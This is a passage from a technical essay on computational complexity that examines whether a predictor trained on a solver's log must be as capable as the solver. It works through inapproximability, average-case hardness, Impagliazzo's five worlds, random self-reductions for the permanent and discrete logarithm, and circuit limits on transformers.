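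On other formulas it may satisfy no more than 7/8 of the clauses. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed share above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas that have a satisfying assignment. An efficient algorithm that always satisfied 88 per cent of the clauses in satisfiable formulas would therefore imply P = NP, even though satisfying 87.5 per cent is trivial. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, surveys theorems of this kind.

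An ordinary reduction can't prove such a result. It may turn a "no" instance into a formula in which only one clause has to fail, and the output of an algorithm that may miss a few clauses need not distinguish that formula from a satisfiable one. The proof needs a reduction in which every assignment to a "no" formula breaks a substantial share of the clauses. Such a reduction follows from the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), by which any certificate for a problem in NP has a longer version that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen digits. A correct certificate always passes, but if the true answer is "no", any purported certificate fails a fixed share of the possible tests. Each test becomes a few clauses, so a fixed share of the clauses must fail too.

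Håstad found a version in which each test reads three digits and checks whether their sum is odd or even. A random string passes half of these tests on average. He proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of tests where some string passes almost all from sets where no string passes much more than half. Each test can be written as four clauses, exactly one of which fails when the test fails. If nearly half of the tests fail, then nearly 1/8 of the clauses fail, which gives the figure of 7/8. The result for formulas in which every clause can hold required a further argument.

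A predictor whose assignments satisfy 87 per cent of the clauses may therefore have learned nothing about satisfiability. Other problems are easier to approximate. The knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, but efficient algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best value.

An answer can be nearly as good as the best one and look nothing like it. Suppose a bag holds at most 10 kilograms and the goal is to pack the most value. One item weighs 10 kilograms and is worth 100, and two others weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth 49 each. The best packing is the heavy item alone. The two lighter items are worth 98 together, but that packing differs from the best one on every item.

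### Answers that are mostly right

The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. Random guessing gets about half the digits of any given binary assignment right. A predictor that gets 60 or 90 per cent of them right seems to have made good progress towards a solution.

A classic argument, presented by Sheldon and Young (2012) in *Hamming Approximation of NP Witnesses*, suggests that reliably producing even one digit of a valid answer is hard. If an efficient program could take any satisfiable formula and print the value of one variable in some satisfying assignment, we could solve the formula in n runs by fixing the variables one at a time, as in the search by yes-or-no questions. No such program exists unless P = NP.

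That argument needs a new run for each variable. In *Computing from partial solutions*, Gál, Halevi and colleagues (1999) showed that a fragment of one solution can be enough. They turn a formula into a larger one with N variables, where N is polynomial in the original number of variables. Any N^(1/2+ε) correct values from a satisfying assignment of the larger formula are then enough to solve the original efficiently. Here ε is any fixed number above zero, and the construction is random and works with high probability. If N is a million and we ignore ε, a thousand values are enough, or 0.1 per cent of the assignment. Finding such a fragment is therefore as hard as finding a whole solution.

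This relies on an error-correcting code. In *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes*, Kumar and Ron-Zewi (2026) describe such codes as redundant ways to represent data, so that the original can be recovered after some parts are corrupted.

For example, we can protect the numbers 2 and 3 by treating them as the line y = 2 + 3x and recording its height at each whole number x from 0 to 6, which gives 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20. If we know that two of these heights are correct, we can use them to find the line and recover 2 and 3, even if the other five are missing.

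If some of the seven heights are wrong and we don't know which, we need more correct heights to find the line. With two wrong heights, the true line still passes through five points. Any other line meets the true line at most once, so it can pass through at most three points, one correct and two wrong. The true line is therefore the only one that passes through five points.

With four wrong heights, only three points remain on the true line, and other lines may also pass through three points. There are at most seven such lines, because seven points form only 21 pairs and each line uses up three of them. A decoder can return all of these lines as a list of candidates. For a problem in NP, such a list is enough, because it is easy to check each candidate against the formula and discard the false ones.

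Kumar and Sivakumar (1999), in *Proofs, codes, and polynomial-time reducibilities*, used codes of this general kind for every problem in NP. Their certificates are encoded versions of the ordinary ones. A polynomial-time checker can confirm the answer from any N^(2/3+ε) digits of an N-digit certificate, if those digits are known to be correct. With slightly more than polynomial time, N^(1/2+ε) digits are enough. If the errors could be anywhere, the checker needs a string that agrees with a correct certificate in N/2 + N^(4/5+ε) places. For a million digits, again ignoring ε, these thresholds are 10,000, 1,000 and about 563,000.

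An efficient program that always got 57 per cent of the digits of such a certificate right would therefore solve the problem, at least for certificates long enough to make ε negligible. Sheldon and Young report that better codes later reduced the exponent from 4/5 to 3/4 and then to 2/3. This lowers the 57 per cent threshold to about 51 per cent at a million digits.

A solver's log, though, contains ordinary assignments with no code built into them. Feige, Langberg and Nissim (2000), in *On the hardness of approximating NP witnesses*, extended the result to ordinary answers for 3-SAT, three-colouring and most of the other problems on a well-known early list of NP-complete problems. They showed that it is NP-hard to get substantially closer to a correct answer than a random guess. For 3-SAT, Sheldon and Young give the threshold as a distance of n/2 − n^(1−δ) for some small constant δ > 0.

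The proof builds the code into the formula, so that some variables stand for the digits of an encoded solution and the rest are helpers that make the clauses work. Feige and colleagues then add many copies of the encoded digits, with clauses that force each copy to equal the original, until the helpers are a negligible share of the variables. If an assignment has appreciably more than half of its values right, it must have more than half right in at least one copy, and decoding that copy yields the whole solution.

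Sheldon and Young found a simpler proof that needs no code and gives a stronger threshold, n/2 − n^ε for every fixed ε > 0. Take a formula with 10 variables and add 100 copies of its first variable, with clauses that force them all to be equal. Suppose an efficient program always finds an assignment that differs from a satisfying one in at most n/2 − √n variables. With 110 variables, it gets at most 44 wrong and at least 66 right. At most 10 of the correct ones are original variables, so at least 56 of the 100 copies are correct, and their majority value is a correct value for the first variable. Fixing that value and repeating this for the other variables solves the formula.

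For some problems, the difficulty begins almost exactly at these thresholds. In vertex cover, the task is to choose at most k of a network's n points so that together they touch every link. Sheldon and Young's algorithm prints a string with one digit per point, all zeros if k is at most n/2 and all ones otherwise. If a cover of at most k points exists, at least one such cover matches the string in at least half of the digits.

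Sheldon and Young proved that, with another artificial encoding of answers, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee getting even half of the digits right unless P = NP. Random guessing gets at least half right about half of the time, and it almost always succeeds if it may fall short by a margin on the order of √(n log n) digits. Under the same assumption, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee even this lower score. If one could, its output would rule out every candidate answer too far away from it. Relabelling the remaining candidates and running the algorithm again would rule out more, until so few were left that a program could check them all.

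On the timetabling office's formulas, which don't contain a hundred copies of one variable, it can be easy to get a high share of the digits right. Suppose each lesson has 40 variables, one for each combination of room and hour, and a valid timetable sets exactly one of the 40 to 1. A predictor that prints only zeros then agrees with every valid timetable in 97.5 per cent of the digits but schedules no lessons.

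## Average-case hardness: the same problem under different distributions

A predictor that prints only zeros gets most digits right on the timetabling office's formulas but not on most others. The NP-hardness of 3-SAT, however, does not depend on which formulas the predictor receives. Average-case complexity instead defines hardness relative to a particular source of instances. Theorists began to develop it in the 1970s, partly for cryptography and partly because people had to solve NP-hard problems in practice and often succeeded.

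### Distributional problems

A distributional problem is a problem paired with a probability distribution over its instances. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) uses a separate distribution for each size n, so that "hard" can still describe how difficulty grows with n. 3-SAT with the office's formulas and 3-SAT with randomly drawn clauses are different distributional problems, and either could be easy while the other is hard.

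Most of the theory covers only samplable distributions, meaning those that a polynomial-time program can generate from random bits. This restriction probably matters little for a solver's log. As Bogdanov and Trevisan remark, one can argue that any distribution occurring in nature should be samplable.

An algorithm can fail on a small share of instances in two ways. An errorless heuristic prints either the right answer or, with probability at most δ, "don't know". An erring heuristic always prints an answer, which is wrong with probability at most δ. A correct 3-SAT program with a ten-minute time limit is errorless because it never prints a false answer, though it sometimes runs out of time.

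Replacing every "don't know" with a guess turns an errorless heuristic into an erring one. The reverse is harder because wrong answers look like right ones. For 3-SAT, a checker can replace every assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula with "don't know", but it can't detect when the heuristic answers "none" for a formula that has a satisfying assignment.

A learned predictor resembles the heuristic that can err. It assigns probabilities to possible answers for every formula, and training doesn't teach it to output "don't know" unless the log contains that phrase. A user could discard low-probability answers, but training doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are right.

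A low loss limits how often the predictor errs. Suppose its loss averages 0.05 bits per complete answer. Every instance on which it gives the solver's answer a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit of loss, so such instances make up at most 5 per cent of the total. On the rest, picking the most likely digit at each step reproduces the solver's answer. A proof that no efficient erring heuristic can match the solver with δ = 0.05 would therefore show that no efficient predictor can reach this loss, but ruling out only errorless heuristics would not be enough.

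### Polynomial time on average

Bogdanov and Trevisan show that mean running time, though the natural measure of average difficulty for an algorithm that never errs, is a poor definition of it. Suppose algorithm A takes n² steps on every input of n binary digits except one, on which it takes 2^n. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the exceptional one adds only one step to the mean. Let B be the same algorithm on a machine that squares every running time. Theorists normally treat such a slowdown as harmless, since the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. But B takes 4^n steps on the exceptional input, which adds 2^n to its mean. For n = 100, A's mean is about 10,000 steps and B's is about 1.3 × 10^30, even though B needs only 100 million steps on every other input.

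The median avoids this problem but is too lenient. An algorithm that takes polynomial time on 70 per cent of inputs and exponential time on the other 30 per cent has a polynomial median.

Levin proposed a better definition in 1986. In an equivalent form, an algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if the probability that it takes t steps or more is at most p(n)/t^ε, for some polynomial p and some fixed ε above zero. It may take exponential time on some inputs, provided that those inputs are exponentially rare. Equivalently, if each running time is raised to some fixed power ε above zero, the mean of the results is at most a polynomial in n. B meets this condition with ε = 1/2, because the square roots of its running times are A's running times.

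Any algorithm that satisfies Levin's definition can also be turned into an errorless heuristic. If it hasn't finished after (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps, it stops and prints "don't know", which happens with probability at most δ. With ε = 1/2, cutting failures from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent requires allowing 100 times as many steps, but the running time is still polynomial in n and 1/δ.

### Colouring random graphs

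A graph is a set of points with links between some pairs. Deciding whether three colours are enough to give every two linked points different colours is NP-complete for graphs in general. Suppose, however, that a coin toss decides whether to link each pair. A simple backtracking program colours the points in a fixed order and backs up whenever two linked points share a colour. Herbert Wilf proved in 1984 that its expected running time on these random graphs stays below a fixed limit however large the graph is, as Mann and Szajkó (2013) recount in *Average-case complexity of backtrack search for coloring sparse random graphs*. For three colours, the program visits about 197 partial colourings on average, whether the graph has twenty points or a million.

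The search stays small because a dense random graph soon produces a contradiction. Ten points have 3^10 = 59,049 possible colourings. In each one, at least 12 pairs of points share a colour, and the colouring survives only if none of those pairs is linked. A coin toss decides each link, so the chance that 12 given pairs are all unlinked is 1 in 4,096. On average, then, at most about 14 colourings survive, and an exact calculation gives 5.3. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points, so the chance of survival eventually falls much faster than the number of colourings rises. The average number of survivors peaks at about 37 for six points and drops to 0.02 for fourteen. Adding these averages over all stages of the search gives the figure of 197.

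The same calculation shows that fewer than one in 40 million random graphs with twenty points has a 3-colouring. A predictor that always printed "none" would almost never disagree with the solver, so it would have a very low loss on an NP-complete problem without having learned anything about colouring.

Wilf's result depends on the density of the graphs. Tossing a coin for each pair links every point to about half of the others, whereas a country on a real map has only a few neighbours, however large the map. Mann and Szajkó proved that if the probability p of a link shrinks as the graph grows, the expected number of partial colourings grows without limit, however slowly p shrinks. For three colours and an average of more than about 3.3 links per point, this number grows in proportion to √(1/p) times e^(1.81/p). If p is 1/ln n, where n is the number of points, it grows roughly as n^1.81,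 which is still polynomial. But if each point has ten links on average, p is about 10/n and the number grows like e^(0.18n), which is exponential.

Almost no large random graph with ten links per point has a 3-colouring, so "none" is again nearly always the right answer. Here the backtracking program does an exponential amount of work on average to reach an answer that the predictor can print without any search. This counts directly against premise 4, that the predictor needs about as much computation as the solver. It also shows how much the two kinds of heuristic can differ, since an errorless algorithm would have to prove that each graph has no colouring before printing "none".

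With fewer links, running times can vary greatly. *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs*, by Jia and Moore, analyses two backtracking algorithms for 3-colouring sparse random graphs. At suitable densities, each algorithm has some chance of finding a colouring without backtracking and some chance of backtracking exponentially many times, and neither chance vanishes as the graphs grow. These algorithms therefore don't run in polynomial time on average in Levin's sense, even if the median run is short. Programmers often restart a slow run with different random choices, which Mann and Szajkó say works surprisingly well for many NP-hard problems.

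### Random 3-SAT

Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2. Difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables. As this ratio rises past about 4.27, large formulas go from nearly always having a satisfying assignment to almost never having one, and the change becomes more abrupt as the number of variables grows.

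A rough calculation shows why to expect this change. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying assignments on average. This average falls below one when m/n exceeds about 5.19, and well above that ratio almost every formula is unsatisfiable. The true threshold is lower because a few formulas have a huge number of satisfying assignments and raise the average. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 220,000, but a large share of the formulas have none.

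Backtracking programs take the longest near the threshold. With few clauses, most early choices can still lead to a satisfying assignment, so a program seldom has to back up far. With many clauses, contradictions appear after fewer choices, which cuts off large parts of the search. At any fixed ratio above the threshold, the work still grows exponentially with n, but at a lower rate. Near 4.27, a program can make many choices before it finds that an early one was wrong.

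The threshold is useful for testing language models because satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are both common there, so a predictor can't do well by always giving the same answer. But the evidence that these formulas are hard comes from the performance of known programs. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that researchers believe random 3-SAT is hard at certain ratios, but that no hardness result supports this belief. Uriel Feige took it as an assumption and proved that some other problems would then be hard to approximate in the worst case.

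The ratio is also a poor guide to formulas from other sources. In the timetabling office's formulas, each lesson has 40 variables, one for each room-and-hour combination, and ruling out every pair of combinations takes 780 clauses, or 19.5 per variable. A random formula with that ratio would almost certainly be unsatisfiable, but these clauses are easy to satisfy if the university has plenty of free rooms.

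### Five possible worlds

Theorists would like to show that particular distributional problems are hard on average if any problem in NP is. An ordinary reduction isn't enough. The translation from map colouring to 3-SAT, for example, produces formulas with a very special structure, and an algorithm that solves 99 per cent of random formulas could fail on all of them. Levin therefore required that a reduction produce each instance at most a polynomial factor more often than the target distribution does. An algorithm that rarely fails on the target distribution then also rarely fails on the instances the reduction produces.

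Using reductions of this kind, Levin, and later Impagliazzo and Levin, found problems that are complete for the average case. One is to decide whether some certificate makes a random program accept a random input within a given number of steps. If an algorithm solved this problem efficiently on average, every problem in NP would be easy on average under every samplable distribution. However, these instances are artificial, and no one would log a solver's answers to them. Levin and Venkatesan (2001) found a more natural complete problem, a generalised form of colouring the edges of a random graph. No one has proved a similar result for random 3-SAT. The theory implies that if any problem in NP is hard on average, 3-SAT is hard on average under some samplable distribution, but Bogdanov and Trevisan call that distribution very unnatural.

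In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in how hard NP problems are and in what cryptography can achieve. In the table, a one-way function is one that is easy to compute but hard to invert on random outputs, and public-key encryption lets people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key.

| World | NP easy on every instance? | NP easy on average? | One-way functions? | Public-key encryption? |
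|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | yes | yes | no | no |
| Heuristica | no | yes | no | no |
| Pessiland | no | no | no | no |
| Minicrypt | no | no | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | no | no | yes | yes |

Impagliazzo illustrated the differences with a schoolteacher who wants to set problems that the young Gauss can't solve. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but inventing one takes the teacher as long as solving it takes Gauss, up to a polynomial factor. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily invent hard problems but can't solve them either. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, the teacher can invent hard problems together with their answers.

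Heuristica is the most problematic of these worlds for the imitation argument because 3-SAT is hard there only in the worst case. For any samplable source of formulas, an efficient program could find satisfying assignments for all but a small share of the satisfiable ones. A predictor could then give valid answers to nearly every formula in the log without being able to solve 3-SAT in general. Premise 2, that Q is hard, would hold for 3-SAT as a whole but not for any distribution the log's formulas are likely to come from.

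Current knowledge doesn't exclude Heuristica. If one-way functions exist, then some problem in NP is hard on average under a samplable distribution, and if such a problem exists, then P ≠ NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan believe all three statements are true but note that no one has proved the converse of either implication. The most direct way to prove that P ≠ NP implies average-case hardness would be a reduction from the worst case to the average case, but theorists have found serious obstacles to such reductions for NP-complete problems.

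### Weighting instances by simplicity

Average-case and worst-case difficulty coincide under the universal distribution, which gives each string x a weight of 2^(−K(x)). Here K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, so each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but for most strings of a million coin tosses, no program is much shorter than the string itself. Ray Solomonoff discovered a version of the distribution in 1964 while looking for a way to predict how sequences continue.

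Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that under the universal distribution, the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is of the same order as its worst-case running time. One of their examples is Quicksort, which takes on the order of n log n steps on average to sort a randomly ordered list of n items, but n² steps in the worst case, typically when the list is already sorted or nearly so. Sorted lists have short descriptions, so the universal distribution gives them a lot of weight, and the average rises to the order of n².

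Computational Complexity (2004) summarises the proof idea as follows. If the worst inputs are few, they have a short description and therefore a high weight. A short program can find the slowest input of length n by running the algorithm on every input of that length. That input therefore has at least a fixed fraction of the total weight at length n, and this fraction does not depend on n. The average running time is at least that fraction of the worst-case running time.

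Bogdanov and Trevisan present a version for heuristics that sometimes err, which is more relevant to predictors. If a polynomial-time program errs with probability at most 1/n³ on inputs of length n from the universal distribution, it can err on only finitely many inputs. Otherwise, at some large n, the first input on which it erred would have a description only slightly longer than log n bits, and the probability of that input alone would exceed 1/n³. If a polynomial-time predictor met this limit for the yes-or-no version of 3-SAT, P would equal NP. The limit is strict, allowing an error probability of only one in a billion for formulas of 1,000 binary digits.

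Li and Vitanyi argued that real inputs often follow a distribution close to the universal one. If an algorithmic process generates each instance x with probability P(x), then P(x) is within a constant factor of the universal weight for most of the instances it generates. Training data have something in common with the universal distribution, since text and timetables contain many regularities and ordinary compression programs can shrink them.

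But two distributions can agree on most instances and still give different average running times. The distribution of coin-toss graphs in Wilf's result has a very short description, so it is close to the universal one in this sense, yet the backtracking program visits only 197 partial colourings on average. The graphs that take exponential time have a tiny total weight under coin tosses but a substantial weight under the universal distribution.

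The constants are also a problem. The factor in Li and Vitanyi's comparison can be as large as 2^k, where k is the number of bits needed to describe P, and describing the office's distribution would require describing its courses and rooms. The fixed fraction in their theorem similarly shrinks as the procedure for finding the slowest input takes more bits to describe. If that description, which includes the algorithm itself, takes 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the average running time is at least about the worst case divided by 2^1,000. For a program that tries all 2^n assignments, that lower bound is less than one step until n reaches about 1,000.

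No program can compute K(x) for every string, and no program guaranteed to finish can draw samples from the universal distribution. So nobody can train a predictor on a log drawn from this distribution or measure exactly how close an existing log comes to it. Compressing the log gives only an upper bound on its complexity.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for how long the shortest program takes to run. A short program can find a solver's slowest formula of a given length, but it has to run the solver on every formula of that length, and a timetabling office doesn't produce formulas this way. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) studied a distribution based only on programs that finish within a time limit. Under a hardness assumption, it showed that this distribution is samplable and gives every instance at least as much weight as any other samplable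 distribution does, up to a polynomial factor. This is a more realistic model of where data come from, but the average case is no longer guaranteed to be as hard as the worst. In Heuristica, NP-complete problems would be easy on average under any samplable distribution, including this one.

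## Problems whose typical instances are as hard as the worst

Even assuming P ≠ NP, no one has proved that random 3-SAT formulas are hard on average. For some other problems, theorists have proved that an efficient program that is right on most random instances could be used to solve every instance efficiently. If such a problem is hard in the worst case, its random instances are hard too, so the imitation argument needs no further assumption about typical inputs.

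### Random self-reduction

These proofs use a random self-reduction, a way to answer any instance of a problem by asking about random instances of the same problem. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, define it as a pair of efficient procedures. The first takes an instance x and some coin tosses and produces a list of new instances, called queries. The second uses the same coin tosses and the answers to the queries to work out the answer to x, and it must be right for at least three quarters of the possible coin tosses. The distribution of each query may depend on x only through its size.

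In the most useful case, each query is equally likely to be any instance of its size. So a predictor that is usually right on random instances is usually right on each query, no matter how contrived x is.

### The permanent

The permanent of a square matrix is a sum with one term for each way to choose one entry from every row so that no two share a column. Each term is the product of the chosen entries. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. If the entries are 1s and 0s that record which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

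The determinant contains the same products as the permanent but subtracts some of them, and it is easy to compute. No one knows an efficient algorithm for the permanent. Rao (2020) explains in *Lecture 14* that every problem of counting the certificates for an NP problem, such as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, reduces to computing the permanent. These counting problems form the class #P, and an efficient algorithm for the permanent would imply P = NP.

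The self-reduction uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. Suppose a solver logs the permanents of uniformly random n × n matrices, and a predictor trained on the log errs on at most 1/(3(n+1)) of such matrices, where p is greater than 3(n+1). A surrounding program can then use the predictor to find the permanent of any matrix A:

1. Pick a uniformly random matrix R.
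2. Ask the predictor for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R, and so on up to A + (n+1)R.
3. Find the polynomial of degree at most n that passes through these n + 1 values, and print its value at zero.

Each entry of A + tR is linear in t, and each product in the permanent multiplies n entries, so the permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. Its values at any n + 1 distinct points determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A.

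Each query is also a uniformly random matrix, because multiplying R by a non-zero t only rearranges the possible remainders and adding A only shifts them. So the predictor errs on each query with probability at most 1/(3(n+1)). Although the n + 1 queries are related, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. That sum is at most 1/3, so the program is right with probability at least 2/3. If it repeats the procedure 500 times with new choices of R and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer falls below one in a billion.

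For example, let p be 11 and let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so its permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Suppose the random matrix R has rows (2, 5) and (4, 3).

| t | Rows of A + tR, modulo 11 | Permanent | Modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 7) and (7, 7) | 70 | 4 |
| 2 | (5, 1) and (0, 10) | 50 | 6 |
| 3 | (7, 6) and (4, 2) | 38 | 5 |

The value of a quadratic at 0 is three times its value at 1, minus three times its value at 2, plus its value at 3. Here that is 12 − 18 + 5 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. If the predictor had answered 7 instead of 6 for the second matrix, the result would have been −4, or 7 modulo 11, so a single error can make the final result wrong.

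For 100 × 100 matrices, the permitted error rate is 1 in 303. An average loss of 1/303 of a bit (about 0.0033 bits) per complete answer would guarantee an error rate no higher than this. With p = 307, guessing evenly among the remainders gives a loss of 8.3 bits.

### What the predictor does and what the surrounding program does

A predictor that meets this standard may still always fail on particular matrices. Suppose that p = 11 and the predictor prints 0 for every 2 × 2 matrix whose top-left entry is 0, but is right on all others. One matrix in 11 has 0 in that position, which is within the permitted error rate of one in 9. The predictor always prints 0 for the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (3, 4), whose permanent is 6. But the surrounding program computes the permanent correctly whenever the top-left entry of R isn't 0, which happens 10 times in 11.

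With larger matrices, a predictor could be wrong on every instance that people care about with no measurable effect on its loss. The matrices that describe workers and jobs contain only 0s and 1s, and such matrices make up fewer than one in 10^21,000 of the 100 × 100 matrices modulo 307.

So the predictor and the surrounding program together solve every instance. If "solves" means being right on every instance, Premise 4, that the predictor solves Q and needs about as much computation as the solver, is false of the predictor alone. But the surrounding program adds only polynomial work, so if no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one, computes permanents, then no efficient predictor can stay within the permitted error rate at every size.

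### How little accuracy is enough

Later work greatly reduced the accuracy the predictor needs. The surrounding program can query the predictor at more than n + 1 values of t and treat the answers as an encoded message with errors, like the seven heights on the line y = 2 + 3x. If the list of answers is long enough and fewer than half are wrong, decoding recovers the polynomial. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) reports that the reduction then works for predictors that are right on slightly more than three quarters of random matrices. With such a predictor, less than a quarter of the answers are wrong on average, so the chance that half or more are wrong is below one half.

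*Hardness Amplification via Group Theory* (2024) recounts that Jin-Yi Cai and colleagues went much further in 1999 by using a list decoder, which returns several candidate polynomials when most values are wrong. The surrounding program can identify the right candidate by computing permanents of smaller matrices, since a permanent can be expanded in terms of these. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010) gives conditions under which computing the permanent for only a share α of random n × n matrices is as hard as any problem in #P. The share must be at least 1 over some polynomial in n, and the prime must exceed (3n/α)². For 100 × 100 matrices and a share of 1 per cent, the prime must exceed 900 million. With a prime that large, a predictor that was wrong on 99 per cent of random matrices would still be enough to compute every permanent.

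*New Techniques for Constructing Rare-Case Hard Functions* (2024) describes a result by Feige and Lund that, under stronger assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm can be right on even an almost exponentially small share of matrices of 0s and 1s.

All of these results require exact answers. Modulo a prime, an answer that is off by one is no more useful than any other wrong answer, but with real or complex entries, a predictor could be nearly right. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* shows that it is #P-hard to approximate the permanent of every complex matrix, and also #P-hard to compute it exactly for most matrices with random entries drawn from a bell curve. Approximating it for most such matrices is conjectured to be hard too, but this has not been proven. This case matters for a predictor whose loss tolerates both rare failures and small errors.

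Unlike an ordinary program, a predictor also has a log of answers that took the solver a long time to find. *Spoofing Generalization* (2021), a machine-learning paper, argues that these answers can't make random permanents easy. Suppose a short, efficient program could predict the permanents of random m × m matrices from a list of other such matrices and their permanents. Someone without a solver could start with 1 × 1 matrices, whose permanent is their only entry. Each permanent of size m + 1 is a sum of entries multiplied by permanents of size m, which the program can compute using the self-reduction. This gives a list for the next size, and repeating this would make permanents of every size easy to compute.

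### Other polynomials, and discrete logarithms

The proof uses only the fact that the permanent is a polynomial of low degree. Feigenbaum and Fortnow credit Richard Lipton with pointing out that the method covers such polynomials in general. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019) lists further uses, including a proof that an exact calculation in a model from statistical physics is hard on average.

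The method can extend 3-SAT to a polynomial. Any yes-or-no function of n binary digits agrees with some polynomial of degree at most n wherever the inputs are 0s and 1s, and that polynomial has a random self-reduction. But the polynomial's values at random points aren't answers to 3-SAT formulas, so a solver's log wouldn't contain them.

The discrete logarithm has a simpler reduction. The problem is to find the exponent k, given a prime p, a base g whose powers give every non-zero remainder modulo p, and the value x = g^k modulo p. To hide x, we multiply it by g^B for a random exponent B and query the predictor for the logarithm of the product. The product is equally likely to be any non-zero remainder, and its logarithm is k + B, so we subtract B to get k.

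If p = 11, g = 2, x = 3 and B = 5, the query is 3 × 2^5 = 96, which is 8 modulo 11. The predictor outputs 3, because 2^3 = 8. Subtracting B gives 3 − 5 = −2, which is equivalent to 8 because the powers of 2 modulo 11 repeat every 10 steps. This is correct, since 2^8 is 3 modulo 11.

Anyone can check a proposed logarithm by raising g to that power. If a predictor is right on 1 per cent of random queries, the surrounding program can keep trying new values of B until an answer passes the check, which takes 100 attempts on average. This reduction keeps p and g fixed, so it doesn't show that logarithms are equally hard for different primes.

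### Shuffling five cups

The next example is a problem that an ordinary program can solve quickly. Five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways, and these rearrangements form a group called S5. In the word problem for S5, the input is a list of n rearrangements, called a word, and the task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing them all in order. A program that combines the rearrangements one at a time needs only n − 1 steps, each a table lookup.

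This is hard to do in few parallel steps. A circuit can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 rearrangements. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows like log n. TC0 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve at one fixed depth for all n, using gates that can test whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem for S5 is complete for NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, the two classes would be the same. Theorists believe that they differ, but no one has proved it.

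Random elements and their inverses turn any word into a random one. Take a word of three rearrangements, g1 g2 g3, pick random rearrangements r1, r2 and r3, and write

(g1 r1) (r1⁻¹ g2 r2) (r2⁻¹ g3 r3)

where r1⁻¹ undoes r1. Each inverse cancels the random element before it, so the new word has the same effect as g1 g2 g3 r3. Undoing r3 gives the answer to the original word. Each bracket is equally likely to be any of the 120 rearrangements, whatever the other brackets are. A predictor that is right on 90 per cent of random words therefore lets the surrounding program be right on any given word with probability 0.9.

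Each bracket combines at most three rearrangements, however long the word is, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute all the brackets at once. It can also take a majority vote over many repeats, using suitable random choices fixed in advance for each word length. If TC0 circuits were right on 60 per cent of random words of every length, they could solve the problem for every word, and TC0 would equal NC1.

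A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compute only functions in TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision and must print its answer at once. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no amount of training will keep such a network's accuracy on random words above 60 per cent at every length. It therefore could not maintain the low loss assumed in Premise 3 on this log as the words grew longer, even though the solver's program is trivial. Traces showing the combined rearrangement after each step would remove the difficulty, because the network would need only one table lookup at a time.

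### Lattices

A lattice is the set of points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The vectors (5, 8) and (3, 5), for example, have lengths of about 9.4 and 5.8, but −3 times the first plus 5 times the second is (0, 1), which has length 1. Finding the shortest non-zero vector is easy in two dimensions, but no one knows an efficient method for hundreds of dimensions.

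In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that if an efficient program could find shortest vectors in most lattices from a certain samplable distribution, another could approximate the length of the shortest vector in every lattice, to within a factor polynomial in the number of dimensions. Bogdanov and Trevisan call finding these vectors the first problem in NP whose average-case hardness, under a samplable distribution, follows from a reasonable worst-case assumption. Later researchers based public-key encryption on similar results.

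Ajtai's theorem links an exact task on random lattices to an approximate task on all lattices. The approximate task is known to be in both NP and coNP, so yes and no answers both have short certificates. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) point out in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* that this makes the task unlikely to be NP-hard. Lattice problems, like the discrete logarithm, therefore give the imitation argument a record of answers that is plausibly hard to predict, but this hardness relies on a more specific assumption than P ≠ NP.

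### The barrier for NP-complete problems

A similar reduction for 3-SAT would make the imitation argument much stronger, but there is good evidence that the usual kinds don't exist. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, then the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. A non-adaptive reduction chooses all its queries before receiving any answers, as the reduction for the permanent does.

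The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to questions such as "are there values for these variables that make the formula true for every choice of the others?" Each further switch between "there are" and "for every" adds a level. A collapse to the third level would mean that switches beyond that level add no new problems. Theorists generally believe all the levels differ.

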